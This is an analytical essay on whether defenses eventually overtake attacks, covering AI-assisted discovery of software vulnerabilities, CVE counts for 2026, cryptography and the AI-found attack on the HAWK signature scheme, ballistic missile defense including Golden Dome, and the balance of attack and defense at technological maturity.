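A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so defenders who search long enough should find them all, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter looked for this effect in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in the original code less and less often. Progress was slow, since half of the reported flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years.

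Removing a whole class of flaw at once, as Anderson suggests, can speed this up. Many serious flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and some programming languages make most of these mistakes impossible. Google started writing new parts of Android in these languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

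In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of what a program should do, then construct a computer-checked proof that the code does it. In 2009, a group in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. If the proof's assumptions hold, several common kinds of flaw cannot occur in that code. In a later test by the US defense research agency DARPA, professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and seL4 kept them from reaching the flight controls.

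The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take some 90,000 person-years. AI may greatly reduce this work, but proofs cover only what people thought to write down. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors could leak secrets even from correct programs, a danger few proofs had covered. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), adds that a machine-checked proof is very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

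A cheaper method is to remove features and connections that nobody needs, which leaves attackers less to work with. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude searched 25 open-source projects for such needless exposure. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this kind of reduction "the one thing that reliably works". It also works against undiscovered flaws, because attackers cannot use flaws in deleted code.

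### New code, old machines and deceived people

Real programs keep changing, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a system and defenders find and fix 20 percent of the remaining ones each year. The number of flaws settles at 500. If AI doubles the speed of both programming and repair, the number stays at 500. Defenders gain only if repair speeds up more than programming does, or if they catch flaws before release, as Google did when its AI found one in the widely used database program SQLite.

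Even a perfect patch does nothing until somebody installs it. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the English health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Automatic updates shorten the delay but can cause failures themselves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages, since an attacker can usually tolerate a tool that sometimes fails.

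Attackers can also get in by deceiving people. Somebody spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux systems use, and then hid a back door in it. An engineer discovered this in 2024 because his logins were taking half a second too long. Better design can prevent some deception, though. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no employee who had lost a work account to a fake login page since it began requiring physical security keys the year before.

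### What the counts for 2026 measure

If defense wins only after thorough searching, discoveries of flaws should surge before it wins, and they have. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in the main public catalogue of software flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate count found 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI caused most of the increase.

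Some of the increase has other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organizations clearing their backlogs and people examining open-source projects they had ignored. Linux kernel developers also give catalogue numbers to bugs that may not be security flaws. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) quotes their reasoning that "any bug could be a security bug".

About 1.4 percent of the flaws are known to have been exploited, and VulnCheck says this share has held steady. If it stays the same, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. At 1.4 percent, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate this share, partly because more organizations may now add flaws to the catalogue.

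The number of attacks is therefore more informative than the share, but the evidence on it is mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. Google's analysts, using a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise to attackers getting faster at using flaws that already have a patch (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Such a rise mainly hurts those who install patches late.

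So far, AI has increased the discovery of software flaws much more than their exploitation. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. This is consistent with defenders being ahead, but it is too early to be sure. Attackers do not announce what they have found, and some will exploit this year's flaws in later years on machines that still lack the patch.

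### Finding is not fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and publishes the results, which its critics and supporters have both used. On November 2 the total was 37,966 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as everything the model suspected, before anyone had checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

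VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, just 15 more than in early September, although the company had added nearly 12,000 candidates in that time. But the ledger seems to undercount repairs, since Anthropic (2026) listed 629 known patches on its summary page the same day. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

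The summary page is the better guide to the trend, because Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved its figures from May:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Developers patched a growing share of the flaws, yet the number still unpatched tripled. Some of those were only weeks old in November, so the backlog may shrink if Anthropic slows its reporting or developers patch faster.

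The first delay is in checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company cannot find enough human capacity to validate its models' findings. Its new service sends findings straight to developers who sign up, which moves the checking to them. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had judged 25 of the 34 published reports by November, according to VulnCheck. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

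Some teams can fix far more flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of problems in a single release cycle, according to APNIC. These repairs help users who install them promptly, but they do not show how many flaws remain. If later releases also contain many fixes, Mozilla could be running down a large stock of old flaws, or new code could be replacing the flaws it removes. Only a lasting fall in the number found, with searching as intense as before, would favor the first explanation.

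People with similar AI tools are also starting to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested they might. Anthropic has seen rediscovery become more common, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months. From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. Overlapping discoveries help defenders only when developers fix flaws quickly. If a developer leaves a known flaw unrepaired for a year, overlap makes an attacker more likely to find it too. Anthropic accepts that some repairs, including those to critical infrastructure, will take longer than its new deadlines.

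### Organizations that patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

A fix that takes two weeks can come too late. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system. Its developers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it, for more than 200 million patients. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks on decoy copies in VulnCheck's network began within a day, and that the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks in 23 days.

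*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that vulnerable companies have always outnumbered the criminals able to attack them, so a company could spend little on security and reasonably expect to be left alone. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $20,000 in skilled labor and brings in $5,000 on average. Criminals would lose money on it and wouldn't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, thousands of small firms become worth attacking even though their defenses are no worse than before. The paper predicts that most of them will invest in security only after suffering serious damage.

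### Why longer keys favor defenders

Encryption gives defenders a stronger advantage than searching for flaws does. With a good cipher, the quickest way to read a message without the key is to try every possible key, and a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. The standard cipher, AES, uses 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key requires about 40 percent more computation from the user but makes the attacker's search 2^128 times longer. Even with the shorter key, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

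Faster computers help defenders more than attackers, because extra computation strengthens encryption far more than it helps break it. The advantage is smaller in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. RSA, the best-known public-key system, needs a key of about 3,000 bits to match the security of AES with a 128-bit key, and about 15,000 bits to match AES with a 256-bit key. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length, so governments and companies are now moving to newer systems.

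All of this depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and nobody has proved that they are. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is roughly the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Green is fairly confident about ciphers like AES, whose designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. He worries more about public-key systems, which need neatly structured problems with a hidden shortcut. People have found only a handful of these problems, and too few experts have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attack exists. In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world in which ordinary ciphers are secure but public-key encryption is impossible. Strangers would then have to exchange keys in person or through someone they both trust.

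One method, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption. It combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and is used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content, however powerful their computer, because every message of that length is equally consistent with what they intercepted. The difficulty is delivering the keys. An embassy could fill a one-terabyte drive with random numbers, have a courier carry a copy home, and send a billion one-kilobyte messages, but a shop could not do the same for a million online customers. Pads also fail when people misuse them. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had used some of its pads twice.

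### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 an AI model showed how quickly confidence in one of these problems can fall. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, then found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the effort at about 60 hours and $100,000.

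The halving applies to the size of the mathematical problem an attacker has to solve. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that this reduces the operations needed to break the two versions intended for use, from 2^150 to 2^108 for the smaller and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the larger. The first is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, but 2^108 operations would still take about ten years at a billion billion a second. In practice, the attack has broken only a deliberately weakened version, which took a few hours on one server. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was at risk.

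Larger keys could have restored HAWK's security, but its designers withdrew it the next day. They explained on their website that simple remedies such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive with schemes that NIST has already chosen. A public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes in HAWK's smaller version and 3,661 in its larger one. Falcon, one of the chosen schemes, needs about 1,560 bytes in its smaller version and is not vulnerable to the attack. Longer keys add little work for defenders compared with the work they add for attackers, but they can still make a scheme less practical than an alternative.

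There had been some warning of the weakness. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that HAWK would lose half its bits of security if an attacker learned one particular mathematical fact about it. In May 2026 NIST named the novelty of HAWK's assumptions as a main challenge, according to a participant quoting it in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Green finds it most worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Other schemes that few experts have studied may have similar weaknesses.

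The nine candidates that NIST was still considering in May came from four areas of mathematics, which *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes as insurance against a breakthrough in any one of them. Green also considers the timing lucky, because the world is choosing its new encryption just as AI becomes good at testing it. If somebody finds a weakness before deployment, the designers lose their scheme, but once billions of devices use it, the same discovery could leave those devices exposed for years while people replace it.

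### Damage before the lag closes

A late repair cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Spies can store encrypted traffic today and read it once they have a way to break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safer encryption, and *z* the years until attackers can break the old kind. Some secrets will come out too early if:

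*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay private for 25 years, switching to new encryption takes 10 years, and attackers need 20 years to break the old encryption, then the last records sent under the old system become readable 15 years too soon. Such secrets need protection long before the attack exists.

Keeping a serious discovery quiet for a while can help defenders, but only if they use the time to replace the weak systems, and only until somebody else makes the same discovery. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that unpublished breakthroughs prompted the concern and that nobody had broken RSA at its usual length of 2,048 bits. The two companies then said in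 a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings, but announced no pause.

Most other damage from software has been repairable. The NotPetya attack of 2017, perhaps the most expensive so far, cost about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of that year's world GDP. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk was also lucky, because the only surviving copy of some essential network data was in an office in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. When hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, operators worked the switches by hand and restored it within hours.

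These attacks were thousands of times too small to count as civilizational devastation. A months-long blackout across several continents could be far worse, since water, food and medicine all depend on electricity, but nobody has shown that software flaws alone could cause one. The danger is greatest where patches come late and people can no longer run the equipment by hand. Large technology companies may be well protected decades before the last water utility is, so civilization remains vulnerable until its essential services are safe.

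## Nuclear weapons and the limits of missile defense

Nuclear weapons are the longest test so far of whether protection eventually catches up with destruction. Physicists set off the first nuclear explosion in 1945, and more than eighty years later no country can protect its cities from a full-scale attack by a major nuclear power. Bostrom noted that adequate protection may never be possible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the danger comes from governments rather than lone attackers.

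The United States has spent about $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, on defenses against ballistic missiles since 1957. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society, concludes that none of these systems has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. A single warhead that got through could kill a million people in a large city.

### Three chances to stop a missile

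A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, 11,000 kilometers away. Defenders can try to stop it while its engines burn, while its warhead coasts through space, or as the warhead falls toward its target.

The first stage, the boost phase, lasts three to five minutes. The burning rocket is bright and has usually not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop everything it carries. But to protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor would have to hit North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of launch, and the faster-burning, solid-fueled Hwasong-18 within about 145. Determining where the missile is going takes the first 65 seconds for a Hwasong-15 and the first 45 for a Hwasong-18. That leaves 100 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18, during which an interceptor flying at 5 kilometers a second covers no more than 500 kilometers.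 Ships and drones would have to stay 100 to 200 kilometers off the coast for safety, and their interceptors would have to chase a missile that is flying away from them over China. Giving officers 30 seconds to check that the alarm is real would shorten an interceptor's reach against a Hwasong-15 by about 120 kilometers.

Each interceptor in orbit would spend most of its time away from North Korea, so many would be needed to keep one within reach of a launch. The American Physical Society estimates that defending against a single Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 interceptors, and a single Hwasong-18 would take 1,600. Defending against ten Hwasong-18s launched together would take 16,000, or 36,000 if officers had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. These figures assume that every interceptor works, and defenses of these sizes would still leave Alaska and the northernmost American cities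 undefended.

The second stage, midcourse, lasts 20 to 30 minutes and gives defenders the most time to intercept a warhead. But there is no air in space to slow light objects, so metal-coated balloons and rocket debris follow the same path as a warhead. Attackers can also hide the warhead inside one of many similar balloons. The interceptor's own sensor picks up these objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light. An attacker could explode a warhead in space to disrupt the radars as well. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

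In the final stage of flight, air resistance separates light decoys from heavy warheads, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. Interceptors therefore have to be very close to whatever they protect. One battery might cover a city or a military base, but covering a whole country would take a great many batteries.

### How close to perfect a shield must be

Suppose defenders overcame these problems well enough that each interceptor had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If they fire two at each warhead, a warhead gets through only when both miss. If interceptors fail independently, the defenders stop each warhead with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and all *n* warheads with probability 0.99^*n*. With four interceptors per warhead, the probability of stopping them all is 0.9999^*n*.

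| Warheads | Expected to get through (two interceptors each) | Chance that none gets through (two each) | Chance that none gets through (four each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 90% |

Four interceptors per warhead would give defenders good odds even against 1,000 warheads, but they would need 4,000 interceptors. The United States relies on 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and each costs about $70 million. At that price, 4,000 would cost $280 billion. If every warhead traveled with nine convincing decoys, defenders would need 40,000 interceptors, which would cost $2.8 trillion.

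The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently. Interceptors of the same design may share a fault, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. If there is a 10 percent chance that a shared fault or a decoy defeats every interceptor at once, the chance of a perfect defense against 100 warheads falls only from 37 to 33 percent. But the expected number that get through rises from 1 to about 11, because in one case out of ten all 100 arrive. Firing four interceptors at each warhead instead of two would lower that number only from about 11 to 10.

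Even the 10 percent may be too generous. Attackers choose when to strike and look for shared weaknesses, so once they find one, the defense may fail every time.

A missile defense could fall well short of perfection and still prevent civilizational devastation. If 10 warheads out of 1,000 got through and each killed a million people, 10 million would die. No government would call that adequate protection, but 10 million people is only about 0.1 percent of humanity, far below Bostrom's 15 percent threshold. But existing defenses are nowhere near able to stop 99 percent of a large attack.

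### From Reagan's shield to Golden Dome

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, hoping to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Over the next decade, the United States spent about $30 billion on lasers, particle beams, orbiting interceptors and other ideas, but deployed no missile defense system.

Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze set a demanding standard for the program in 1985. A defense should be able to survive an attack on itself and should be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than the missiles the other side would need to add to overcome it.

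Current American defenses fail Nitze's cost test. The American Physical Society estimates that an extra missile would cost about $20 million, based on the cost of the Minuteman III. Firing four ground-based interceptors at it would cost $280 million, or 14 times as much, even if it carried no decoys. For interceptors in orbit, the study estimates a cost ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

#### What the tests have found

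The United States rushed its ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California into service to meet a 2004 deadline set by President George W. Bush. It installed most of them before their design had passed an interception test. Between 1999 and 2024, the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests. With so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

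Real attacks would probably be harder to stop than the missiles used in tests. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference to tell them apart. No test has involved several missiles arriving together. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, and concludes that the full system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But American plans call for firing four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so ten or so decoys could use up the stock. The physicists expect American capabilities to remain low for at least 15 years, even against North Korea.

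Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done better. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Israeli and American defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten hit their targets, including two air bases, but did little damage. If those ten had carried nuclear warheads and reached cities, they would have killed millions of people. The missiles were also easier to stop than intercontinental ones, because they were less than half as fast as an intercontinental warhead and many of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

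#### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. In May he put the price at $175 billion and spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric, 2025, *Dome of Delusion*).

A year later, the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system able to do roughly what the order described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office based its estimate on an assumed design because the Pentagon had not released one. Interceptors in orbit make up about 60 percent of the cost. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the 7,800 orbiting interceptors in the estimate could engage only ten targets at once. They would therefore cost more than $70 billion for each missile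 they could engage in a simultaneous attack. The office expects that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimates misunderstand the design. The two figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and probably different systems. In September 2026 he described a narrower aim than the president's. He said the program would defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing defenses, and that the second, due in 2035, will include newer technology, such as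 lasers and other directed energy weapons.

Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein has conceded the interceptors may cost too much to build.

Funding is also uncertain. Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program has already committed all of it. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that Congress may never pass, and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators responsible for defense spending want to add $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and get an independent cost estimate. The war with Iran has used up interceptors that the military must replace, which could delay Golden Dome further (Army Times, 2026).

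In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) point out that the orbiting interceptors closely resemble Brilliant Pebbles, a design from Reagan's missile defense program in the 1980s. Rockets are now much cheaper, and SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites, so launching thousands of interceptors is no longer far-fetched. But satellites in low orbits fall back to Earth after some years, so the owner has to keep replacing them. Lair and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily find effective ways around such a defense.

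### How a partial shield can make war more likely

A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the warheads an enemy has left after the shield's owner strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 50. If the other country launches all its warheads, 950 get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 95 percent of the other's warheads, only 50 remain for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all.

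The shield therefore makes striking first more attractive to the country that owns it. The other country has reason to build more missiles, to keep them ready for launch at the first warning, or to use them early in a crisis before it loses them. The American Physical Society observes that missile defense gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

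In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976, months after completing it. In 2002 the United States left the treaty to build defenses against states such as North Korea.

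Russia has since announced several weapons meant to get past American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. The physicists' study links this partly to American plans to arm some 60 warships with interceptors, which together could outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

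It is hard to tell how much of the buildup missile defense has caused. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 14 years after the 1972 treaty, so limiting defenses did not end the arms race by itself. In 2010, eight years after leaving the treaty, the United States agreed with Russia on new limits for long-range nuclear forces. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, notes that the Obama administration held back from defenses against Russia and China partly because it believed both would become more cooperative. Supporters of missile defense can reasonably say that this restraint achieved little. Opponents can answer that Chinese planners have to prepare for what American defenses may become in twenty years, whatever the current president promises.

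Whether missile defense is stabilizing also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos or command posts help a country retaliate after an attack, which makes a first strike against it less attractive. Golden Dome's new emphasis on defending against decapitation attacks could therefore be stabilizing. But interceptors that cover the whole country can protect cities from retaliation as well as leaders from a surprise attack, and a rival cannot be sure which use the owner intends.

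### Peace without protection

The alternative to missile defense has been to make sure that retaliation always gets through. Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea since 1969. The submarine is there to convince an enemy that destroying London would mean losing its own cities, but it would not save anyone in London if a nuclear attack came.

Deterrence by retaliation is technically much easier than protection. A shield must be nearly perfect to protect cities, because even if it stops 98 percent of 1,000 warheads, the remaining 20 could destroy 20 cities. But a retaliatory force that loses 98 percent of its 1,000 warheads may still deter an attack, because the attacker could lose 20 cities unless it has a shield that can stop the surviving warheads.

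Secure forces also reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. A government that knows its submarines will survive can wait to see whether anything explodes, but one whose missiles are all in vulnerable silos may feel it has only minutes to launch them.

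Deterrence, however, cannot stop a missile launched by accident or without authority. A small shield might stop one or two such missiles, which is probably the best argument for building it. But the Congressional Budget Office warns that a shield that deters small attacks could encourage adversaries to launch large ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

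### A long lag or a permanent advantage

No known law of physics rules out a good missile defense. Lasers are the most obvious hope, because light reaches a rising missile almost instantly. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a 3-megawatt laser, held on target for 5 to 20 seconds, could disable a liquid-fueled missile about 600 kilometers away and a solid-fueled one about 300 kilometers away. The US Navy's current 60-kilowatt laser has a fiftieth of that power and can destroy only soft targets at short range. The Society reports widespread agreement that lasers able to stop intercontinental missiles will not be feasible within 15 years. They could still become feasible later in the century, though missile designers could respond with tougher casings or faster-burning engines.

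Cheaper interceptors would help only to a limited extent, because hundreds have to be in orbit for each one within reach of a missile. At 400 interceptors per Hwasong-15, each could cost no more than $50,000 for the defense to match a $20 million missile. The physicists' figures imply a price of at least $20 million each. SpaceX planned to spend about $830,000 each on its first 12,000 Starlink satellites, including launch. At that price per interceptor, defenders would still spend about $330 million for every Hwasong-15 that North Korea added, or 17 times the missile's cost. For a Hwasong-18, the ratio would be 67 to 1.

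A rich country might accept those ratios against a poor one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could fail Nitze's cost test by a wide margin and still afford protection against a few dozen missiles. In that case, the lack of protection looks like a long delay that better sensors and cheaper satellites may eventually end. The same ratios would be ruinous against China, whose economy is similar in size to America's.

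A complete defense would also have to stop the major powers' other delivery systems, including low-flying cruise missiles, short-range missiles launched from ships near the coast, and underwater drones. As long as states keep thousands of warheads, the attacker's advantage may well be permanent. Negotiated cuts could reduce that advantage more than better interceptors would, since a defense that would almost certainly fail to stop all of 1,000 warheads could have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of 10.

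#### Shelters and food

People can also try to survive the explosions. Switzerland has shelter places for almost its entire population. If a place cost $2,000, sheltering all eight billion people would cost $16 trillion, or $320 billion a year over fifty years, much less than the world spends on its armed forces. Shelters would save many people from fallout and distant blasts but not from a direct hit, and people would need enough warning to reach them. Spreading the population more thinly would reduce the deaths from each warhead, but it would take generations.

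Food may matter more than shelter for surviving a nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, or 4 to 5 percent of humanity. Smoke from burning cities would then block sunlight and ruin harvests, and more than five billion people could starve. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. If the estimate is roughly right, famine rather than the explosions would take the death toll past 15 percent of humanity.

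Governments can prepare for famine after a nuclear war without missile defense. A year's grain for everyone would be about 1.8 billion tonnes, more than half of a normal world harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $450 billion before storage, less than half of the budget office's estimate for a shield like Golden Dome. Governments would have to build up the stock over many years to avoid driving up prices, and they would need ways to distribute it after a war and to grow food in the cold once it ran out. Even if all this worked, the cities would still be destroyed, and world GDP could fall by more than half for over a decade.

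## Arguments about destruction and defense at technological maturity

Engineers may still invent better defenses against nuclear weapons. At technological maturity, though, almost nothing important would be left to invent, so an attack that still beat the best affordable defense would create a permanent vulnerability. Bostrom allowed for this possibility without arguing for it, and nobody can observe a mature civilization, so the case for it rests on general claims about attack and defense. There are more ways to break a thing than to make it work, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Small causes can have vast effects, especially if a weapon copies itself. Human bodies and the living world may also stay fragile whatever people invent.

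### More ways to break than to work

Almost any random change to a watch, a cell or a city makes it work less well, because its parts work together in only a few of their possible arrangements. An attacker therefore has many more arrangements to aim for than a defender, who has to preserve one that works. No invention can change how few arrangements work, so the imbalance looks permanent.

Something can be broken in far more ways than it can be intact, but that does not determine how hard repair is. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions and only one is solved, yet a computer can solve it from any position in 20 turns or fewer. Anyone with a second copy of a burned book can print it again, even though nobody can restore it from the ashes.

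Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that people can send messages reliably over a noisy line by adding a modest number of extra bits. If noise flips one bit in a hundred at random, adding about 9 percent more bits to a long message can make an uncorrected error as unlikely as the sender wishes. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail, by sending each signal along many lines and repeatedly taking a majority vote.

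With von Neumann's method, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each part failing once in 200 operations, would need about 14,000 lines in place of each original one to run for eight hours between errors. Living cells control errors with much less duplication. Their copying enzymes make roughly one mistake in 100,000 letters of DNA, and proofreading and repair reduce this to about one in a billion. Repair need not use much energy either. By a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, correcting a trillion trillion one-bit errors could in principle take no more energy than a fifth of a gram of sugar contains.

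But attackers, unlike random noise, choose their targets. If an attacker picks which 1 percent of the bits to flip, a code that guarantees recovery needs up to about 16 percent more bits, compared with 9 percent for random noise. If the attacker can flip more than a quarter of the bits, no code can guarantee recovery of more than a tiny amount of data. Preserving order against limited damage therefore takes few extra resources, even when the damage is deliberate. Attackers have the advantage where they can do more harm at once than repairs can undo, or where nobody has kept a copy.

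### One success or many

The argument that an attacker needs only one success is weaker when the aim is civilizational devastation, because one success is enough only if the damage spreads by itself or if everyone depends on the same thing. A bomb that killed a million people, for example, would have to go off about 1,200 times, in different places, to kill 15 percent of humanity.

An attack also has to succeed at every step. If an attack has ten steps and attackers manage each one 80 percent of the time, they complete only 11 percent of their attempts. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. No one is known to have died, partly because the cult used a harmless strain made for vaccines.

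But technological maturity would remove much of this protection. Attackers often fail today because they lack know-how or good equipment. If mature tools made each step 99.9 percent reliable, attackers would complete 99 percent of ten-step attacks. Having many steps would then help defenders only if somebody was watching for the attack and could interrupt it.

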